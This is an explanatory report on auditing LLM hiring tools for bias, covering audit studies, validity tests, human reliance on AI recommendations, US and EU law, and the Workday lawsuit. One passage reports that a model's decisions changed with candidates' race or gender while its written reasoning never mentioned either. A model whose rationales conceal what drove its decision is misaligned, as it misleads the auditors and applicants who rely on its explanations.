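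A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the overall rate. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points between White and Black names is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large US employers. But the model approved 91 per cent of candidates, so those with White names were approved about 2 per cent more often, while those with Black names were rejected about a quarter more often. Claude 3 Haiku approved 25 per cent, and its gap of 5.8 points gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

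*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the largest gaps in favour of Black candidates and women. With a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly equal rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, one open model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over four wordings of the instruction not to discriminate, and 15 points with a single wording. Every gap that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

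Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, and the gaps stayed about the same, so those phrases don't seem to explain the result. The instruction not to discriminate is another possible cause, since the size of the gap varied with its wording. But all these prompts included the instruction, so the comparison can't show whether it pushed the models towards Black candidates.

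### Why the audits disagree

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri and colleagues tested four embedding models, which retrieve résumés by comparing texts. When they changed a name to signal another race or gender, an average of 46 per cent of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. But changing to another name from the same group had a similar effect. With one model, replacing line breaks with spaces displaced 73 per cent of the top five. That model most often favoured White men, while another most often favoured White women. Retrieval audits therefore measure a general sensitivity to small changes in text as well as any social bias.

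Sample size also affects how often audits find significant differences. Seshadri and colleagues found unequal representation in 3.7 per cent of tests when they analysed each job advertisement separately, and in 30.7 per cent when they combined advertisements for the same occupation. Smaller differences can be detected in larger samples. Wilson and Caliskan also ran one test per occupation, which helps to explain why so many of their results were significant.

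A model that judges two applicants separately can approve both, as in the Hong Kong study, but a model that ranks them has to put one first. An audit's findings also depend on which versions of a résumé it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. A Gemini model scored one weak résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. Anyone who compared only the Black names with the nameless résumé could have mistaken a reaction to names in general for racial bias.

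In Karvonen and Marks's study, asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap that had appeared when the prompt included details about Meta. Telling the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought a gap back. Neither instruction has an obvious connection with race, so an employer could hardly have predicted its effect.

The role a prompt assigns can also change what a score means. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had models rate job advertisements from the point of view of job seekers. For advertisements with subtly exclusionary wording, the models gave their lowest ratings, about 6.8 out of 10, when they took the role of Black men or women. These low ratings could be a reasonable estimate of how Black applicants would react, rather than a bias against them.

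The direction of bias may depend on which output is measured. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more likely to approve women for an interview, but when Keita and colleagues asked its predecessor to estimate salaries, a man's name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate. A single model could recommend women more often and still give them lower salary estimates. Keita and colleagues also cite an audit of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, so saying that the model "favours minorities" would be wrong for Black men.

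Most of these audits use American names and jobs. In the Singaporean résumé study, models tended to favour the Chinese and Caucasian versions, while the Australian study found almost no difference in scores. An advantage for Black applicants in the United States is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats minorities elsewhere.

### Whether models choose the better candidate

A hiring model can select groups equally and still be bad at choosing people. Researchers struggle to test this because they seldom know which applicant is better. Some compare a model's choices with human ratings. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* describes *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) as using past hires, but the people who made those hires may have been biased or mistaken.

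Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by constructing pairs with a known answer:

1. They collected 186 job descriptions and had a model separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones.
2. A model wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications.
3. It made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing the same number of required ones.
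4. For equal pairs, it reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications. The researchers then gave the two copies different names, or awards and memberships that stated a race or gender.

Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could choose either candidate or neither. A sound judge should pick the stronger candidate, or choose neither if the two are equal. The ranges in the table cover résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

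| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Abstained between equals, software engineers | Abstained between equals, nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% | 61% |
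| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |

When a man and a woman with equal qualifications applied for a software engineering job, Llama 3.3 70B chose each 1 per cent of the time, a result that would look excellent in an audit of selection rates. But it also failed to choose the better candidate in at least half of the unequal pairs that were closest in qualifications. Abstentions made up 94 per cent of its errors, so its equal rates came largely from declining to choose.

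Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, reached equal rates by often choosing arbitrarily. Among pairs of equally qualified nurse practitioners, it chose the man 36 per cent of the time and the woman 35 per cent, so in more than two thirds of those pairs it picked one candidate without a reason. When it erred on pairs with unequal qualifications, it usually picked the weaker candidate.

Reporting only the ratio between selection rates can also make one of the better models look like the worst. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the woman in 4 per cent of equal software engineering pairs and the man in almost none, which makes the ratio extreme. But it abstained in the other 96 per cent, and it was the most accurate of the nine models on unequal pairs.

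When the models could not abstain, they chose White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Among software engineers, however, the models chose White applicants more often than Black ones when abstention was allowed. The option to abstain can therefore affect the direction of a gap as well as its size.

The known answers make this a stronger test than comparing models with past hires, but they assume that every qualification counts equally and that more is always better. A recruiter might reasonably call two candidates equal when one has a single extra preferred skill, so some abstentions in the closest pairs may be sound. The test résumés were also tidier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues adapted résumés posted on Reddit, the models' accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. Prompt wording also affected the results. One rephrased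 prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4's abstentions between equal candidates from 95 to 72 per cent, while another raised Gemma's from 37 to 89 per cent.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more accurate. The method is easy to repeat on newer models because it can produce new pairs from current job descriptions.

### What generated text adds

Most of these audits reduce the model's output to a choice, a score or a rank. Seshadri and colleagues also examined résumé summaries. They had six models summarise résumés under Black and White men's and women's names, in 100 or 200 words and in the first or third person. They scored each summary for reading ease, reading time, sentiment, subjectivity and regard, which is how favourably a text portrays a person, and tested whether the average score differed between versions of the same résumés.

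Significant differences appeared in up to about 20 per cent of the tests for race and 3 per cent of those for gender. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the highest figures are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the percentages are the share of tests that found a significant difference, not the share of candidates affected. At one point the researchers suggest that 20 per cent of candidates could receive less favourable descriptions, which doesn't follow. A significant difference can be tiny, and the percentage doesn't show which group did better. The résumés behind the 20 per cent figure differed in their extracurricular sections as well as their names. In one published example, the Black woman mentors at Black Girls Code and the White woman at Girls Who Code, so even accurate summaries of their résumés would differ.

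To check that their measures captured something recruiters care about, Seshadri and colleagues asked six hiring professionals to choose between 200 pairs of summaries. The summaries differed in whether they gave figures for achievements, how broad they were, and whether they stressed individual or team contributions. Most of the professionals had preferences, though not always the same ones, and all five measures detected the differences. Because the researchers had introduced those differences deliberately, the exercise doesn't show that a recruiter would notice the smaller changes that came with a different name. Nghiem and colleagues later linked such changes to ratings, but only ratings from judge models.

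Generated explanations can also hide bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor who reads only the rationales could therefore miss the bias, and would need to compare the decisions and rationales for matched candidates.

### How recommendations change people's choices

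Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never rejected applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more people from one group than the other. The researchers made the AI recommendations neutral in some cases and favourable to one group in others.

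The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose a mostly White shortlist, based on 1,526 completed scenarios.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about three quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured the other group about three quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
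| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices matched that bias almost exactly. Their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's only when it recommended nobody from one group. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates when the AI always recommended the other group than when it made no recommendation.

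Taking an Implicit Association Test beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent. This result is tentative because none of the individual comparisons was significant.

The experiment is good evidence that human review doesn't reliably remove bias, but a recommendation would probably influence professional recruiters less than it influenced the participants, who came from an online panel and had nothing at stake. The qualified candidates were also so similar that following the recommendation was an easy way to decide. The experiment is more like reading a rationale that ends in a recommendation than reading a neutral summary.

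### The evidence on religion

None of the selection, scoring and ranking audits above compared applicants by religion, which Castleman and colleagues name as a subject for future research. Some studies confound religion with race. Wilson and Caliskan's Black names include Abdul, Wilson and colleagues' include Mohammad, and Seshadri and colleagues' include Khadijah and Kareem, so an apparent effect of race could partly be an effect of presumed religion. Keita and colleagues' Arab applicants raise the same problem.

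Most of the direct evidence comes from tests in which a model invents the applicants. Bai and colleagues found a bias against applicants marked as Arab or Muslim, a category that combines religion with ethnicity. Arif and colleagues compared generated CVs and other texts, and their results for Muslims varied by model. Neither study shows how a model would describe a Muslim and a Christian with the same record.

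Testing for this bias is still worthwhile because Keita and colleagues cite field experiments in which employers discriminated against applicants from countries with large Muslim populations. Findings about race can't replace such a test. A model that favours Black applicants over White ones, perhaps because its developers worked on that comparison, may not have had similar training on religion.

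## What the law requires of a hiring bias audit

Employers in the United States and the European Union may not discriminate by sex, ethnicity or religion, whether they rely on interviews, scores or generated summaries. The duty to audit a hiring tool is much narrower. Where it exists, it usually requires comparing how many applicants from each group pass a stage of hiring, not what the tool writes about them.

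### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who pass a stage. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 Muslim applicants and 40 of 100 Christian applicants, the ratio is 0.75.

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. Small samples can produce low ratios by chance, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, pair the rule with a significance test, following guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. For the example above, the test gives

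*z* = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 1.48

where 0.35 is the selection rate for both groups together. The threshold is 1.96, so a ratio of 0.75 with these numbers could be due to chance. At the same rates, the difference would become significant with about 175 applicants in each group.

A low ratio can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. A high ratio doesn't prove that the practice is fair, either. If 95 of 100 applicants from one group pass and 80 of 100 from another do, the ratio is 0.84, but applicants from the second group are four times as likely to fail.

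### Equal selection rates with unequal text

Suppose a tool writes a summary of each applicant and recommends whether to interview them, and the Muslim and Christian applicants have equivalent records.

| Outcome | Christian | Muslim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends an interview | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Summary mentions leadership, among those recommended | 30 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 0.50 |
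| Manager hires the applicant after reading the summary | 12 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.50 |

An audit of the tool's recommendations would report only the perfect ratio in the first row. The employer might later notice the gap in hiring, but would have no reason to connect it with the summaries. If the manager had hired equal numbers from each group, no selection rate would show that the tool described the groups differently. Equal rates can also hide instability in individual results when the changes balance out across groups.

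A tool that only writes summaries has no selection rate of its own. To calculate one, an auditor must either record which applicants pass the next human decision or turn the text into a score.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

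The law covers tools that produce "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

Generated text fits this definition only in part. A rationale that ends by recommending an interview contains a recommendation. The rule also counts assigning a skill or trait to a candidate as simplified output, so a summary that calls someone a strong leader might qualify. But the rule excludes software that only translates or transcribes existing text, and a vendor could argue that a factual résumé summary does little more than that. Even an evaluative summary falls outside the law if the recruiter treats it as one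 consideration among several.

An auditor must compare groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not by religion. The racial categories come from a federal reporting form that has traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White. A tool could therefore disadvantage many Muslim applicants without producing a low ratio in any required category.

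For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of a group's applicants who score above the median for the whole sample. An auditor could apply the same method to a leadership score for summaries. If 56 per cent of Christian applicants and 44 per cent of Muslim applicants scored above the median, the impact ratio would be 0.79. However, this method ignores how far above or below the median a score lies. If the median is 5 and a model lowers strong Muslim candidates' scores from 9 to 7, the ratio doesn't change, but comparing matched summaries would reveal the drop.

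The rule requires historical data from real applicants and allows test data only when there is too little historical data. For most established tools, matched sets would therefore supplement the legal audit rather than replace it.

The published summary must give the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It does not have to include prompts or examples of the tool's output. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although that figure might help an applicant bring a discrimination claim.

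Enforcement has been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

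Bommasani and colleagues also cite research on "null compliance", which arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In that research, investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

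### How pooled results hide disparities

An audit can also miss adverse impact if it combines results for different jobs. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers below are invented.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
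|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues tested for this problem with data from pymetrics, a company whose tools screened applicants for many employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model then either recommended each applicant or did not.

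The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. When the researchers combined all the positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, as an earlier analysis by pymetrics had found. The researchers then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race, and corrected for the number of tests.

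| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The affected positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the group selected most often for each position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

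This is strong evidence against relying on pooled audits, particularly because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The federal guidelines already assess adverse impact job by job, but the example calculation in New York City's guidance appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Pooling could also hide bias in an audit of summaries. A model might understate the leadership of Muslim managers and overstate that of Muslim nurses, so the auditor should report results for each kind of job.

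The study also found that 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions received no recommendation at all, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation with 939 applicants, a person needed to apply for 25 positions to reduce the chance of failing every one to below 0.1 per cent. With independent decisions, 10 would have been enough. An impact ratio for a single employer can't detect this kind of exclusion, which can also affect people outside any legally protected group.

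The results may not apply to résumé screening or generated text, because these models scored applicants based on games. About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. They could establish adverse impact, but not whether any employer had acted illegally.

### Recruitment systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers generated evaluations more clearly than Local Law 144 does. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a vendor might claim this exemption for a tool that shortens résumés. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance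 at work, so a tool that judges an applicant's suitability would probably count.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, which under EU employment law includes religious discrimination. Providers must also keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers that use such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not prescribe an impact ratio or a method for comparing passages.

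These duties will not apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same regulation expanded the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This matters for audits of religious bias because EU data protection law specially protects information about a person's religion. An auditor who uses matched sets of invented candidates largely avoids this difficulty, since they don't need to ask real applicants about their faith.

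### Federal and state rules in the United States

The four-fifths rule is mainly a test for disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC later told its staff to close pending complaints based on the theory. In their 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's effect on future policy unclear. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue.

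Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact under its own discrimination law in December 2025. California's regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. California law also protects religious creed, so testing only for race and sex would miss religious bias.

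Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. This gives employers there a reason to test AI tools before using them.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and that all of them rejected him. The plaintiffs also allege, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces and may reproduce their biases. They argue that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Workday denies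 the allegations and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence each side must provide:

- **2024.** The court rejected the claim of intentional discrimination. It also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).
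- **May 2025.** The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. It did not decide whether the tools discriminated.
- **May 2026.** A magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
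- **June 2026.** The court let claims under California law and a disability claim proceed. It dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because she had not received permission to add it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants, and in November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had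 enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

One of the disputed tools rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", so the case concerns scores and rankings more than prose. But the court let the disparate-impact claim proceed partly because the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process", and a similar argument could apply to a tool that writes recommendations.

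The dispute over who was assessed also shows that, without a log of which feature and version processed each application, neither side can easily establish what the software did. Under the privilege ruling, a company can say publicly that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret, so an employer choosing a tool should ask for a report it can read and check.

### What an audit report should record

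The contents below are a recommendation based on research evidence, not a legal requirement. They would let another auditor repeat a test of generated text and judge how much to trust the result.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System version | Exact model and release, settings, reasoning mode and dates of the runs |
| Prompts | Full instructions and job descriptions, including any versions the auditor tried and dropped |
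| Groups | The groups compared, the reference standard, and relevant groups left out |
| Identity cues | Every name, membership or statement used, and how often models and people recognised the intended group |
| Measure | The word list, classifier, judge prompt or rating instructions, and the parts of the passage scored |
| Validation | Agreement with human raters on matched pairs, and the share of planted differences found |
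| Uncertainty | Numbers of résumés and repeats, the repeat baseline, confidence intervals, all comparisons run, and the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect |
| Examples | Some matched passages chosen at random, and those with the largest gaps in each direction |

The auditor should also keep the raw outputs, including refusals. *BiasLab* stores every response with its language, prompt wording and run number. These records helped its researchers correct an error that had scored some disagreements as neutral when models replied in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French. The error affected 4.92 per cent of responses, and the researchers could not have corrected it from the final averages alone.

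The audit report should give results separately for each kind of job and each language, with impact ratios wherever the text leads to a selection. If the employer can't publish real passages without identifying applicants, it can use examples about invented candidates. Random examples matter most because they show what recruiters will usually read, while a pair chosen for its large gap shows only how bad the output can get.
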